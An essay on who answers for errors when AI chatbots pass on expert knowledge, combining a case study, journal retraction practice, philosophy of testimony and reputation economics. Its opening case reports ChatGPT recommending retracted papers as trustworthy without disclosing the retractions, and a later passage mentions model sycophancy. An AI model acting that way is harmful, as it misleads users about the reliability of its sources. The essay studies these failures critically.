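# Accountability when AI models stand between experts and the public

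## What direct accountability is and what a model in the middle changes

Most people learn what experts know secondhand. A producer, such as a doctor, a scientist or a newsroom, makes a claim and puts a name to it. An intermediary, such as an encyclopedia or a newspaper, then selects or alters what it passes on to readers. Large language models, programs that generate text after training on huge amounts of it, have recently become intermediaries too. People ask a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT a question and read the answer in place of the medical guideline, research paper or news report behind it. A model used this way is an intermediary model.

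Putting an AI model between experts and the public raises the questions of who answers for errors, whether corrections still reach readers, and whether experts still have reason to be careful. Direct accountability means that a reader harmed or misled by a claim can identify who made it, demand their reasons, get a correction and impose a penalty.

Most people still don't get news from chatbots. About 10% of Americans do so at least sometimes, and the share is closer to 15% among news consumers under 25 worldwide, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). About half of the American adults who get news this way said they had seen information they believed was inaccurate. These figures don't cover health or science. People also ask chatbots for medical advice and diagnoses, and students and scientists use AI tools to summarize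 research papers, according to an article on the research blog beSpacific, which gives no figures for either group.

### The soy-label case

In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), Leslie McIntosh and Achal Agrawal reported a short exchange with ChatGPT. McIntosh founded Forensic Scientometrics and Agrawal founded India Research Watch; both work on the reliability of published research. They asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It picked out a study by Brian Wansink, a former food researcher at Cornell University, as "the most directly relevant" and described it as peer-reviewed. ChatGPT did not mention that the journal had retracted the study in April 2017, which means it had formally notified readers that they should no longer rely on it.

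The paper appears, from its subject and date, to be "Sensory suggestiveness and labeling: Do soy labels bias taste?", which Wansink and S.-B. Park published in the *Journal of Sensory Studies* in 2002. It overlapped heavily with a 2000 article by Wansink, Park and colleagues, *How Soy Labeling Influences Preference And Taste*, which reported a "phantom ingredient" test. Participants ate a food that contained no soy. Those who saw the word "soy" on the package found the food grainier and less flavorful, with a stronger aftertaste, than those who ate it without the label.

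In the *Retraction Statement* (2017), the journal's editor in chief, Edgar Chambers, and the publisher, Wiley, gave "major overlap" with the 2000 article as the only reason for the retraction. They made no finding that the taste result was wrong, so the soy effect may be real. The journal *Appetite* withdrew another of Wansink's soy papers, on what motivates people to eat soy, partly for "unreliable data", according to BuzzFeed News' *Food Scientist Brian Wansink Is Getting Yet Another Paper Retracted*. A user who had asked for trustworthy research would want to know which paper had which problem, but ChatGPT's answer didn't indicate any problems.

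ChatGPT failed more seriously when McIntosh and Agrawal asked it for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a molecule that restrains immune cells, regulates the immune response. It offered a 2015 paper from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation" to use. The journal had retracted the paper in July 2024 for falsified data.

Two exchanges chosen by people who look for this kind of failure cannot show how often it happens. The post's text also omits the model version and whether ChatGPT searched the web. Researchers have run larger tests on retracted papers, including one reported in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (Thelwall, 2025). The soy case does offer a well-documented chain from the taste test to the chatbot, with a named person or institution at nearly every step.

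### How journals amend a paper

Retraction is the most serious notice that journals attach to a paper after publication. The least serious is a correction, which fixes a factual error that doesn't affect the conclusions. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets minimum standards for corrections in *Corrections and Version Control*. The journal should publish a notice that details the changes, post a new version, archive the old ones and mark them as out of date. Some publishers name the notice according to who made the mistake. Cambridge University Press uses "corrigendum" for an author's error and "erratum" for an error by the journal or publisher.

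An editor normally issues an expression of concern to warn readers about a paper while the facts are still unclear. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, recommends one when concerns are credible and substantial but the editor lacks the information to choose between a correction and a retraction. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* lists the possible outcomes: the editor finds that the paper needs no change, the journal corrects or retracts it, or the matter remains unresolved and the warning stays up permanently.

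NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern* (2024), a set of voluntary recommendations from an American standards body, adopts COPE's definition of retraction. Under that definition, a retraction notice alerts readers to content so seriously flawed or erroneous that they cannot rely on the findings, whether the cause was an honest mistake or misconduct. The grounds used in practice are wider than the definition suggests. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* also lists duplicate publication, the category that includes the soy paper. A retracted article normally stays online with a label. Removal, which takes down the full text, is a separate and rare step for cases such as a court order or a danger to public health.

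Ideally a paper's authors write its retraction, but if they are unwilling or unable, ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* allows the editor to write it alone. Under COPE's 2025 guidelines, journals should also retract a paper when they cannot verify who wrote it, or when "there are serious concerns about accountability for the research" (quoted by Retraction Watch). A paper can therefore be retracted because nobody answers for it, even if its data are sound.

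All this takes time. A November 2026 report from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, sets a target of 25 weeks for most cases, starting when an editor learns of a concern. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* summarizes the timetable. The soy paper was retracted about fifteen years after publication and the TIGIT paper after about nine, though much of that time may have passed before anyone complained. Some errors will never get a notice. ICMJE accepts that an editor may reasonably decline to correct a paper more than ten years old, because the authors or the data may be unavailable.

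### The four parts of direct accountability

A reader who opens the soy paper in its journal can identify the producer at once, because two authors signed it and a journal with a named editor published it. ChatGPT's answer kept some of this information by pointing to a particular study. Traceability is how far a reader can follow a statement in an answer back to its source, and here it was fairly good. But the answer also claimed that this study was the most relevant piece of trustworthy research on the question. Wansink and Park never said that, and by 2017 the journal's position was close to the opposite. The user had asked for that judgment, but no person made it, so it had no producer to identify.

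Wansink's critics demanded reasons at length. Jordan Anaya and colleagues challenged four of his papers about people eating pizza, and the journals had to respond. According to Retraction Watch's *Another retraction hits high-profile food researcher under fire* (2017), Anaya called one published correction the "worst correction ever" and found a later, longer one inaccurate too. The journal that published another of the pizza papers ran an editorial note reporting a robustness check that supported the main findings. Cornell's internal review found numerous mistakes but did not find misconduct. Critics could dispute each of these replies because someone had publicly committed to it.

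A chatbot user can also ask for reasons and will get a fluent reply within seconds. But the model generates that reply too, and nobody who ran the taste test or examined the data has endorsed it. A second user who asks the same question may get different reasons.

People obtain corrections through publication. Once Chambers and Wiley had issued their notice, anyone who looked up the soy paper in the journal could find the notice. The National Academies provided a small example in November 2026, when they postponed their own report on corrections after learning that authors' first names were wrong in some references. They rechecked every citation, explained the errors in *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) and moved the release from November 19 to November 24.

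If a user tells ChatGPT about the soy retraction and gets a better answer, the correction applies only to that conversation. Other people who ask about soy labels see no notice, and no editor writes to those who already received the bad recommendation. To fix the answer for everyone, the developer would have to change the model or the software around it, and users have no established procedure for making that happen.

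Corrections didn't always reach readers before chatbots either. McIntosh and Agrawal found that 19 of the soy paper's 94 citations came after its retraction, as did 60 of the TIGIT paper's 529. These counts may include authors who cited a paper to discuss its retraction. They also leave out people who read the papers without citing them, and chatbot recommendations add more such readers.

In 2017, journals retracted five of Wansink's papers and corrected thirteen. Emails that surfaced in February 2018 suggested misconduct, and that September three journals in the JAMA group retracted six of his papers on one day. Yeager reported in *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher* that this brought his total to thirteen retractions and that he announced plans to retire from Cornell. Other researchers could see this happen. The reputational incentive is what a producer expects to gain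 from being known as reliable and to lose from an error that others trace back to them.

The 2026 recommendation had no further consequences for Wansink, and it is hard to see why it should have. A user who discovers the error can complain or switch to another chatbot. Most users given that answer would never discover the error, because the answer looked complete and described its source as peer-reviewed.

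### Two routes by which a claim enters an answer

Part of a model's output comes from parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. The weights are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training, using enormous amounts of text, until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Facts that recur in the text become easy for the model to reproduce, but the weights contain no index that links each fact to its source.

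A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training cut-off, the date at which its training text stops. A model with a cut-off before July 2024 could not have absorbed the TIGIT retraction. The cut-off doesn't explain the answer about the soy paper, which was retracted more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If that answer came from the weights, a likelier explanation is that more of the training text cited the paper than reported its retraction. Seventy-five citations came before the retraction and so could not mention it, while one short notice and some press coverage reported it. *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted*, in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, quotes Elizabeth-Marie Helms, a librarian at Indiana University, on the general point: "What is 'retraction' to a Large Language Model but another token?"

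The other route is retrieval, in which software turns the user's question into a search, fetches documents, and places passages from them in the model's input. The model writes its answer from those passages, often with links. Retrieval can pick up a retraction issued yesterday, depending on which copy of the paper the search returns and whether that copy is marked as retracted. ICMJE wants the word "retracted" on the abstract, the full text and the PDF, with links between article and notice in both directions, and NISO wants the status in a form that automated systems can read. An old PDF on someone's personal page may have neither. Horizons also reports that Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist in Berlin, blames journals and universities whose reluctance makes it hard even for people to find out that a paper has been retracted.

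Retrieval can also replace one producer's reporting with another's without the reader noticing. Stanford HAI describes a test of six chatbots on same-day BBC stories. One question was what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Such substitutions made up about a third of the wrong answers. When a chatbot fetched the right article, it almost always answered correctly.

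Many products use both retrieved pages and what the model learned in training, so a single paragraph may contain sentences from each source in the same confident tone.

### Who might answer for an error

Warwick Anderson, a reader commenting on McIntosh and Agrawal's post, asked who can be held responsible when a language model makes such mistakes. If a student had made them, Anderson wrote, the supervisor would be responsible for teaching and counselling that student. In the soy case, several parties could fill the supervisor's role.

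Wansink and Park, the producers, answer for what they published, including the duplication. The publisher and its editor answer for accepting the paper and for how clearly they label it now. None of them had any say in what ChatGPT recommended nine years after the retraction.

OpenAI, as the model's developer, chose the training text and shaped how the model responds. Thelwall considers whether AI companies could be liable when their models present retracted findings as sound. A person injured by relying on such a finding might have a claim, but would have to prove that this reliance caused the injury, which is difficult. A defamation claim would require proof of fault. Courts have begun to rule on false statements by chatbots.

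The company that deploys a model is often not the one that developed it. A hospital or newspaper may build a chatbot on a model it licenses, and it then decides which documents the chatbot can search, what instructions it runs under and what warnings it displays. OpenAI fills both roles for ChatGPT.

That leaves the user, who could have looked up the paper and found the notice. A research-integrity specialist would think to do that, but someone asking about soy labels has less reason to, because they went to the chatbot to avoid searching themselves. Stanford HAI notes that about a third of American adults who get news from chatbots said in a survey that they struggle to tell true claims from false ones.

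Proposals differ on who should share the burden of keeping knowledge trustworthy. McIntosh and Agrawal want journals, funders and AI companies to carry it. The National Academies assign a role in keeping the scientific record reliable to authors, editors, publishers, funders, research institutions, peer reviewers and readers, but do not name AI model developers.

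## Philosophical arguments on whether knowledge needs someone who answers for it

When ChatGPT recommended the retracted soy paper, no person had made the judgment it gave the user. Some philosophers think this matters even when such an answer is correct, because taking someone's word requires a person who gives it. Others think a reader needs only an accurate source. The dispute belongs to the study of testimony, which in philosophy means learning from what other people say or write.

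### Depending on people who have the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) began with beliefs he held without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all, and he doubted that he had the mathematical ability relativity requires. If a belief is rational only when the believer has the evidence, then most beliefs in a complex society are irrational and its members become less rational as the society learns more, which Hardwig thought absurd.

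He proposed instead that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are about the expert's training and inquiry, and they add nothing to the case for the claim. For example, a patient might find out that a cardiologist has read the relevant trials, but this doesn't make the evidence from those trials any stronger. A chain of such appeals can be long, but it has to end with someone who has the evidence.

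Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, five groups then analyzed them, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. So a named author may not be able to defend every claim in a paper, but the names identify a group whose members can defend it together.

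This account allows a machine to be part of the chain. If a chatbot accurately reports a medical guideline, the chain still ends with the clinicians who weighed the evidence, and a link lets the reader find them. The soy answer fits only partly, because its claim about taste can be traced to Wansink and Park but its ranking of their paper can't be traced to anyone.

### How a layperson chooses between experts

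Hardwig thought that laypeople should usually defer to experts, but can reasonably refuse if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or won't admit a mistake. Such suspicions matter less among specialists, who can test each other's arguments directly.

In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The novice can compare their arguments, see whether other experts agree, look at credentials, consider each expert's interests and biases, and check their track records. A track record helps most when anyone can see the result. For example, someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Agreement helps only if the other experts reached their views at least partly on their own, so a hundred followers who repeat a guru's view add very little support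 for it.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that people choosing among AI "pseudoexperts" face nearly the same problem. Goldman's tests are harder to apply to these systems. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they can check few of the answers, and the developer may replace the model before they have checked many. Two chatbots that agree may have learned from the same text. A model has no career to protect, but its developer has commercial interests, and language models also tend to agree with users too readily (sycophancy).

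Outside evaluators can measure a model's track record for the public, but readers then have to trust the evaluators. Hardwig accepted the same consequence for human experts. A patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist, for example, is still relying on doctors.

### Giving one's word

Defenders of the assurance view think that treating the expert as a source for the layperson to assess misses what happens when one person tells another something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran (2005) argues that the speaker openly assumes responsibility for the truth of the statement, and that doing so gives the listener a reason to believe it. He distinguishes believing the speaker from merely believing the statement.

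Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, illustrates the difference between being told something and overhearing it with someone who needs to know the time. A woman tells him it is noon, and he does not treat this as any reason to believe it. She can fairly feel slighted, unless he only doubts her watch. If he had overheard her telling someone else, she would have no such complaint, because she would not have invited him to trust her. The invitation also gives her a duty to support what she said. If he does believe her and someone challenges his belief, he can turn to her for a reason, and if she has none, she has culpably misled him.

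The argument, extended to machines, has four premises:

1. A person who tells someone something intends to give them a reason to believe it, and the hearer gets this reason by recognizing the intention.
2. In doing so, the speaker takes responsibility for the claim, which includes producing reasons when the hearer needs them.
3. This responsibility gives the hearer a different kind of reason from evidence that the speaker is usually right.
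4. Only something that can have such intentions and bear such responsibility can provide this kind of reason.

The second premise is close to one part of direct accountability, the reader's ability to demand reasons. This premise doesn't depend on the speaker fearing a penalty, so it is separate from the economic case for holding sources to account.

A speaker's word is weak protection against error, partly because liars give theirs too. In *The Importance of Sincerity*, Putriningrum objects that even if Moran is right about what a speaker offers, assurance is not enough by itself, because sincerity doesn't guarantee that the hearer can tell what the speaker is really committed to. Wansink put his name to more than a dozen papers that journals later retracted, and his name did not protect the readers who trusted it. It did help critics afterwards, because they knew whom to question.

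Hinchman can accept much of this. On his account, telling someone something gives the hearer only a *prima facie* entitlement to believe it, which other knowledge can defeat. A hearer who has seen the speaker bang her watch against a lamp-post has good reason to doubt the time she gives.

### Whether a model can give its word

Philosophers discussed talking machines before chatbots became common. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) considered the automated gate announcement at an airport. An employee who reads the announcement aloud is asserting something, and they saw little reason to treat the same words from a computer as altogether different. They called the computer's version "quasi-testimony". A machine's words qualify if its designers built it to produce them in a way that sufficiently resembles human testimony, and if the words meet a standard like the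 one that would apply to a person in that setting.

Freiman and Miller kept the "quasi" because the machines of the time differed from people in four ways. Machines did not make playful assertions, they followed scripts in narrow settings, they made different kinds of errors, and they lacked moral worth. One computer had charged a driver $81 billion for a tank of gas, a mistake no human cashier would make. Freiman and Miller wrote that unscripted, playful machine speech would require a rethink. Chatbots now joke and answer unscripted questions on almost any subject, so the first two differences have largely gone. The assurance argument depends more on machines' lack of moral worth, which better conversation doesn't change.

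Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, give the fullest argument that models cannot assert anything. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert a claim is to commit oneself to defending it with reasons and acting consistently with it. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, and so has not asserted it. Sparrow and Flenady add that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. Asserting is an act, so a machine cannot be responsible for an assertion and therefore cannot make one. In their view, a model's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it.

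The conclusion about assertion is more convincing than the one about evidence. Brandom also discusses a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. The parrot asserts nothing, but a listener who knows its habits can infer that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, and add that the listener is responsible for the inference. They also accept that a person can vouch for a machine after observing over time that it is reliable. But the machine's output must already have some value as evidence before anyone vouches for it, because otherwise the observer would have no basis for vouching.

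Other philosophers are less sure that chatbots can't make assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the idea that some chatbot output already counts as assertion, though they find the objections weighty. Bell would keep the existing definitions and treat an AI *as if* it were a human testifier where the comparison helps. That is a sensible way to study whom to rely on, but it doesn't provide anyone who will answer for what the chatbot says.

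A chatbot might serve only as a messenger. Freiman and Miller describe a police constable who wonders how his wife is doing. His question passes through a paperboy, a woman hanging laundry and a neighbor before it reaches his wife, and her reply, "I'm fine", returns the same way. The wife is responsible for the content of the reply, and the people in between are responsible only for passing it on accurately. If a chatbot did no more than this, whoever produced a claim would remain responsible for it, and the chatbot's developer would be responsible for the transmission. ChatGPT did more when it chose the soy paper and ranked it above the alternatives.

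### If only reliability matters

The philosopher Ernest Sosa treats testimony as a kind of instrument, a view that Freiman and Miller report and criticize. On his view, people gain knowledge from a speaker or a gauge because its output is regularly true, and it matters little whether anyone has taken responsibility for that output. By this reasoning, people can gain knowledge from a sufficiently accurate model even if nobody answers for it.

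Two examples support Sosa. A person who overhears a reliable remark can learn from it, even though the speaker never invited them to trust it. In one of Freiman and Miller's examples, Sam takes his daughter's temperature and reads 38.2°C. The manufacturer has vouched for the thermometer in general, but nobody has vouched for this reading, and Sam still learns that his daughter has a fever.

Moran and Hinchman can accept this, since they recognize ordinary evidence as another route to belief. Freiman and Miller object that instruments don't become reliable by themselves. Early water and mercury thermometers gave the same readings at 0°C and 100°C but different ones in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted them, kept those they judged best, and used these as the standard for the next generation. Sam depends on that work and on whoever still checks the product.

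A single accuracy figure also describes a chatbot less well than it describes a thermometer, which measures one quantity and which a user can check against a second thermometer. A chatbot answers questions on thousands of subjects, and its accuracy can differ between them. Suppose a model gets 98% of ordinary questions right but only 60% of questions about retracted papers, which make up 1% of its use. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 97.6%. A reader who knows only this figure will badly overestimate the chance that an answer about a retracted paper is right. A source has no single reliability until someone specifies which class of its outputs to count, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem.

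Suppose two readers have no way to check what a chatbot tells them. They ask different chatbots about a drug and get equally confident answers, but one chatbot is highly accurate and the other often repeats withdrawn findings. If only reliability matters, the first chatbot's reader may know something that the second's does not, though neither can tell which position they are in. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, as Freiman and Miller quote him, would say that reliance on an instrument is only as good as the user's own grounds for it, such as its record or reasons to trust its maker, and here neither reader has such grounds.

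Relying on a human expert doesn't automatically solve this problem, because a layperson often cannot check a doctor either. Reliability therefore seems to be a better guide than assurance to whether an answer is likely to be true, but assurance seems to be a better guide to what a reader can demand if the answer is false.

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models can reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established, but have no reflective grasp of why it is true. Even if models are accurate, people who settle for correct answers have less reason to understand them, and Hila expects this to erode understanding if enough people do it. The argument is conceptual, and the same worry might apply to calculators and reference books.

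### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could understand and control what it would do. The makers of a learning machine, such as the company behind an AI model, may be unable to predict its behavior, so blaming them seems unfair, but blaming the machine makes no sense. Sparrow and Flenady extend this to a "testimony gap", in which people may have to answer for claims that they never asserted and could not have verified.

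Others deny that there is any gap. Sparrow and Flenady quote Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms "nothing but tools" and looks for blame among the people who designed, commissioned and supervised them. They also quote Joanna Bryson, who says damage by a robot is ordinarily the operator's fault, or the manufacturer's if it built the robot badly. A society can always make the developer or deployer pay by law, much as it can make an owner pay for damage by a dog.

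The reply works better for some parts of accountability than for others. A company can apologize, compensate a reader and try to change its product, but it cannot give reasons for a judgment that no person made. At best, it can explain how its system produced the answer.

Unpredictability also only partly excuses developers. OpenAI could not have foreseen that one user would ask about soy labels, but any developer can foresee that people will ask about retracted papers and can test how its model responds. Once researchers have published such failures, a company that keeps offering the product knows what kind of error to expect. The responsibility gap is widest for a new kind of mistake and shrinks after someone reports it.

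Sparrow and Flenady don't think the testimony gap can ever fully close, but they describe how people can rely on machines despite it. A suitably qualified person vouches for a machine, has some way of telling whether it works, and accepts that others may dispute this judgment. The community can later withdraw its permission to rely on the machine. A hospital could do this for a chatbot that answers from the hospital's own guidelines. Vouching for a general chatbot would be harder, because no one is qualified in every subject it covers.

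### Trust that comes from rivalry

All these arguments concern one source and one reader. Richard Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, looks at the wider system of journalists, podcasters, bloggers and campaign groups that carries scientific claims to the public. Scientists trust a finding because they can assess its data and methods, which Williams calls internal trust. Most citizens can't, so they rely on external trust, which depends on intermediaries who know a particular audience, explain why a claim matters to it and listen to its concerns. An intermediary can earn trust by surviving challenges from its rivals, so none has to be trustworthy in isolation.

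Williams criticizes the use of AI to label, demote or remove misinformation across a whole society. The developers of such a system cannot know that the claims it flags are false without knowing that its selection process is reliable, and they cannot know that the process is reliable without knowing that the flagged claims are false. Expert consensus only partly solves this problem. Experts sometimes agree for practical reasons while keeping their doubts, and the facts least likely to change, such as that the Sun is a star, are rarely the subject of political disputes. Removing a claim also makes it harder for its opponents to learn why it attracted people and to answer it in terms those people would accept.

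A chatbot that answers questions differs from a system that polices speech, and Williams accepts AI as one fallible intermediary among many. But the argument also applies to chatbots if many readers use one instead of several competing sources. Rivals can read a newspaper's mistakes and criticize them in public, but they don't see a chatbot's mistakes, which appear in private conversations. Competition between AI companies helps less if their models have learned the same errors from the same text.

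Williams raises the most serious objection himself and calls it the symmetry problem. A bad intermediary can copy whatever a good one does to win an audience's trust. A podcaster who spreads false claims about vaccines can know the audience, respect its concerns and survive many public arguments. Williams replies that there is usually no neutral way to separate the good from the bad, and that pretending to have one is worse than admitting this. The reply is a fair warning against a central authority, but it leaves his positive case incomplete. If public argument rewards persuasive falsehoods as well as truths, the trust it produces is poor evidence that a claim is true. Public disagreement still keeps correction possible, but Williams offers no data on how often correction follows.

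### What evidence could count for each position

Counting errors cannot settle whether a chatbot can assert something, but the positions have practical consequences, some of which are testable.

If only reliability matters, an accurate model should serve readers as well as an equally accurate expert, regardless of who is accountable for it. This view is harder to defend if models with high overall scores do badly on particular kinds of question, such as those about retracted papers, with no warning to readers.

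If Moran and Hinchman are right, an error in a model's answer would tend to remain for the next reader, because a reader who found it would get fluent explanations but nobody obliged to stand by them. A product whose deployer publicly vouches for its answers should then do better than the same model without such a deployer. If it does no better, a speaker's responsibility may still matter morally, but it isn't helping readers believe true things.

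Véliz and Bryson's reply depends on companies being able to act on the responsibility others assign them. If a developer can correct a false claim for every user without damaging other answers, closing the responsibility gap is mostly a matter of deciding who should make the correction. If corrections don't last, the developer can compensate people for the harm but can't stop it from recurring.

Williams's argument depends largely on whether rival newspapers, journals and encyclopedias caught many of each other's mistakes. If they did, people who switch to a single chatbot should come across fewer such challenges. Readers are losing less than Williams fears if the old intermediaries mostly copied errors from one another. Hardwig's requirement is easier to check, by following the links under an answer to see whether they lead to someone who had the evidence.

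## Formal models of when reputation keeps a source careful

Moran and Hinchman hold that a speaker owes the listener reasons whether or not the speaker fears a penalty. Economists have mostly studied the penalty, asking when a seller who could get away with poor work today will do good work anyway to protect later sales.

### The repeated-sale model

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, considered firms whose customers can judge quality only after they buy. They left out courts and assumed that managers care about wealth, not honesty. Such a firm can cut quality, charge the usual price and keep the saving. Its customers then tell everyone else, and nobody who wants high quality buys from it again.

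Klein and Leffler showed that the prospect of losing every such customer doesn't deter a firm if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because the firm then earns nothing extra on future sales. Customers have to pay a premium so that the firm has something to lose. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals, and who made a similar point about physicians and lawyers.

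A newsroom or a medical writer faces a similar choice. Care might mean rerunning an analysis or calling a second source, and skipping that work saves its cost, c, once. The premium, p, is the extra income the producer earns each period because people think it is reliable, for example from more subscriptions or higher fees.

Suppose that, with probability q, someone finds the error and traces it to the producer, who then loses the premium in every later period. Future income is worth less than income today, and the discount factor, d, measures how much less. If d is 0.9, then 10 next period is worth 9 now, and 10 the period after is worth 8.1. All the later premiums together are worth p × (d + d² + d³ + …), which equals p × d/(1 − d). The producer loses this only with probability q, so care pays when

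c ≤ q × p × d/(1 − d).

The same condition applies to a producer who plans to be careless every period until caught, because each careless period saves the same amount and risks the same income.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large a price premium must be to keep a seller careful. An earlier draft, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), also covers flaws that customers may never notice. The premium must be at least the interest rate times the saving from poor work, divided by the probability that customers notice the flaw. This is the condition above in another form, since d/(1 − d) is one divided by the interest rate.

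### Detection and tracing

The probability q is the chance that someone detects the error, multiplied by the chance that someone then traces the detected error to its producer.

The numbers in the table are illustrative. Carelessness saves 20 and d is 0.9, so a premium of 10 in every later period is worth 90 today.

| Case | Premium | Detection | Tracing | Expected loss | Does care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
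| Readers use the producer's own text | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36 | Yes |
| Only the premium falls | 6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 21.6 | Barely |
| Only tracing falls | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 13.5 | No |
| Both fall | 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8.1 | No |
| Detection rises and tracing falls somewhat | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40.5 | Yes |

An intermediary model could plausibly cause the fourth case. Fewer people visit or subscribe, which lowers the premium the producer earns from its name, and those who come across an error in an answer can't tell who made it. Weaker tracing also raises the premium needed to make care worthwhile, from about 5.6 with tracing at 0.8 to about 14.8 with tracing at 0.3.

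In the last case, critics use AI to compare published claims with the underlying data, and they find 90% of errors instead of half. The incentive to be careful is then stronger than it was at the start, even though tracing has become harder. The AI system that finds errors doesn't have to be the one that answers readers' questions, so detection could improve while tracing gets harder. But there is a limit to how much better detection can help. If tracing is at 0.3 and the premium is 6, the expected loss is only 16.2 even when every error is found.

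Reputation also gives a source less reason to be careful when the loss comes long after the error. The journal retracted the soy paper about fifteen years after publishing it. If the producer in the first case kept the premium until the fifteenth period after the error, the expected loss would fall from 36 to about 8. Shapiro's draft treats a lag in discovering quality as roughly equivalent to a higher interest rate.

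### When many sources share one answer

Klein and Leffler assumed that customers know which firm made the product. They noted that otherwise the cost of one firm's poor work falls on the whole industry, and quality declines. Sources are in a similar position when an AI model blends many of them into an answer without naming them.

Suppose ten sources contribute equally to such an answer. Someone finds an error half the time, and readers respond by trusting all ten a little less. If the sources together lose a premium of 10 per period, each loses 1, and the careless source's expected loss is 4.5, well below the 20 it saved by being careless. The nine careful sources bear nine-tenths of the damage. These numbers are illustrative too, but the problem gets worse as the number of sources grows.

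Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, models clients who see a person's record imperfectly and so also judge that person by the group. Some people always behave honestly, some always cheat, and opportunists do whichever benefits them more. The clients' response can keep a group mostly honest or mostly dishonest. If most of the group is honest, clients trust anyone without a known bad record, so opportunists benefit from keeping a clean record. If most of the group cheats, clients distrust even people with clean records, so opportunists gain nothing from honesty.

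A single bad period can also make a trusted group permanently distrusted. Those who cheated have less reputation left to protect, so they keep cheating, and newcomers face suspicion for so long that honesty isn't worthwhile for them either. Tirole offered this as an example and had no general proof that bad reputations last longer than good ones. If the same applies to AI answers, a new medical website would gain little from being careful once readers had learned to distrust the answers that draw on it.

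Links under an answer help sources regain some individual reputation, but only if readers follow them. If readers can't see who contributed what, the sources are in Tirole's limiting case, in which members have no incentive to protect the group's name. Dividing the credit is hard even for someone who wants to do it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out that the web has no mechanism to record that one source supplied 40% of an answer's information and another 60%, or to pay them accordingly.

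### Whether the AI company's reputation can do the job

People who buy a car don't know who assembled it. They rely on the brand, and the manufacturer can fire a worker who does poor work. Tirole calls this delegated exclusion. An AI company could fill the same role as the manufacturer if users left a chatbot that made mistakes and the company dropped the sources responsible.

Users always know which chatbot they asked, so they can easily trace an error to the company. The difficulty is detecting the error, as in the soy case. The company's reputation also depends mostly on its average performance. The model in the earlier example did badly on questions about retracted papers, but completely fixing that weakness would improve its overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Few users would notice, so the company would have little reputational reason to pay for the improvement.

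The company would also have to find out which source was careless. It is better placed to do this than a reader, because it can compare many sources on one question and check the pages it retrieves against lists of retractions. It can't do the same for a claim that comes from the model's weights.

To keep a source careful, exclusion must also cause it a significant loss. A fired factory worker loses a wage, but a website that gets no money and few visits from a chatbot loses little when the chatbot stops using it. Payments could give websites more to lose. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) describes a marketplace that Microsoft announced in February 2026 to pay publishers according to how much value their content delivers in use. Its launch partners included the Associated Press and Condé Nast. The paper proposes valuing short factual statements instead of whole articles, in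 a form that publishers can check.

Such a system might restore part of the premium and make statements easier to trace, since each would have a known publisher. It would reward care only if payments stopped when a statement turned out to be wrong. The payments might also be too low. In the model from *Market Design for AI* (2026), an AI firm with enough power as a buyer pays creators too little to elicit the level of effort that is best for society.

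An AI company's reputation is therefore only a partial substitute. It should work best for a product that answers from a limited set of paid, identified sources, and worst for a general chatbot that answers from its weights.

### What AI answers do to the supply of knowledge

The reputation condition covers how carefully a producer works. Several models from 2026 cover what producers publish and whether they keep publishing at all.

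*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models publishers who earn money from search visits. An AI search engine keeps a fraction of each page's value by answering users' questions itself. Publishers can stay open to its crawler, the program that collects pages, or block it and rely on subscriptions and licenses. Blocking has a fixed cost, so the best publishers block first because they can earn the most elsewhere.

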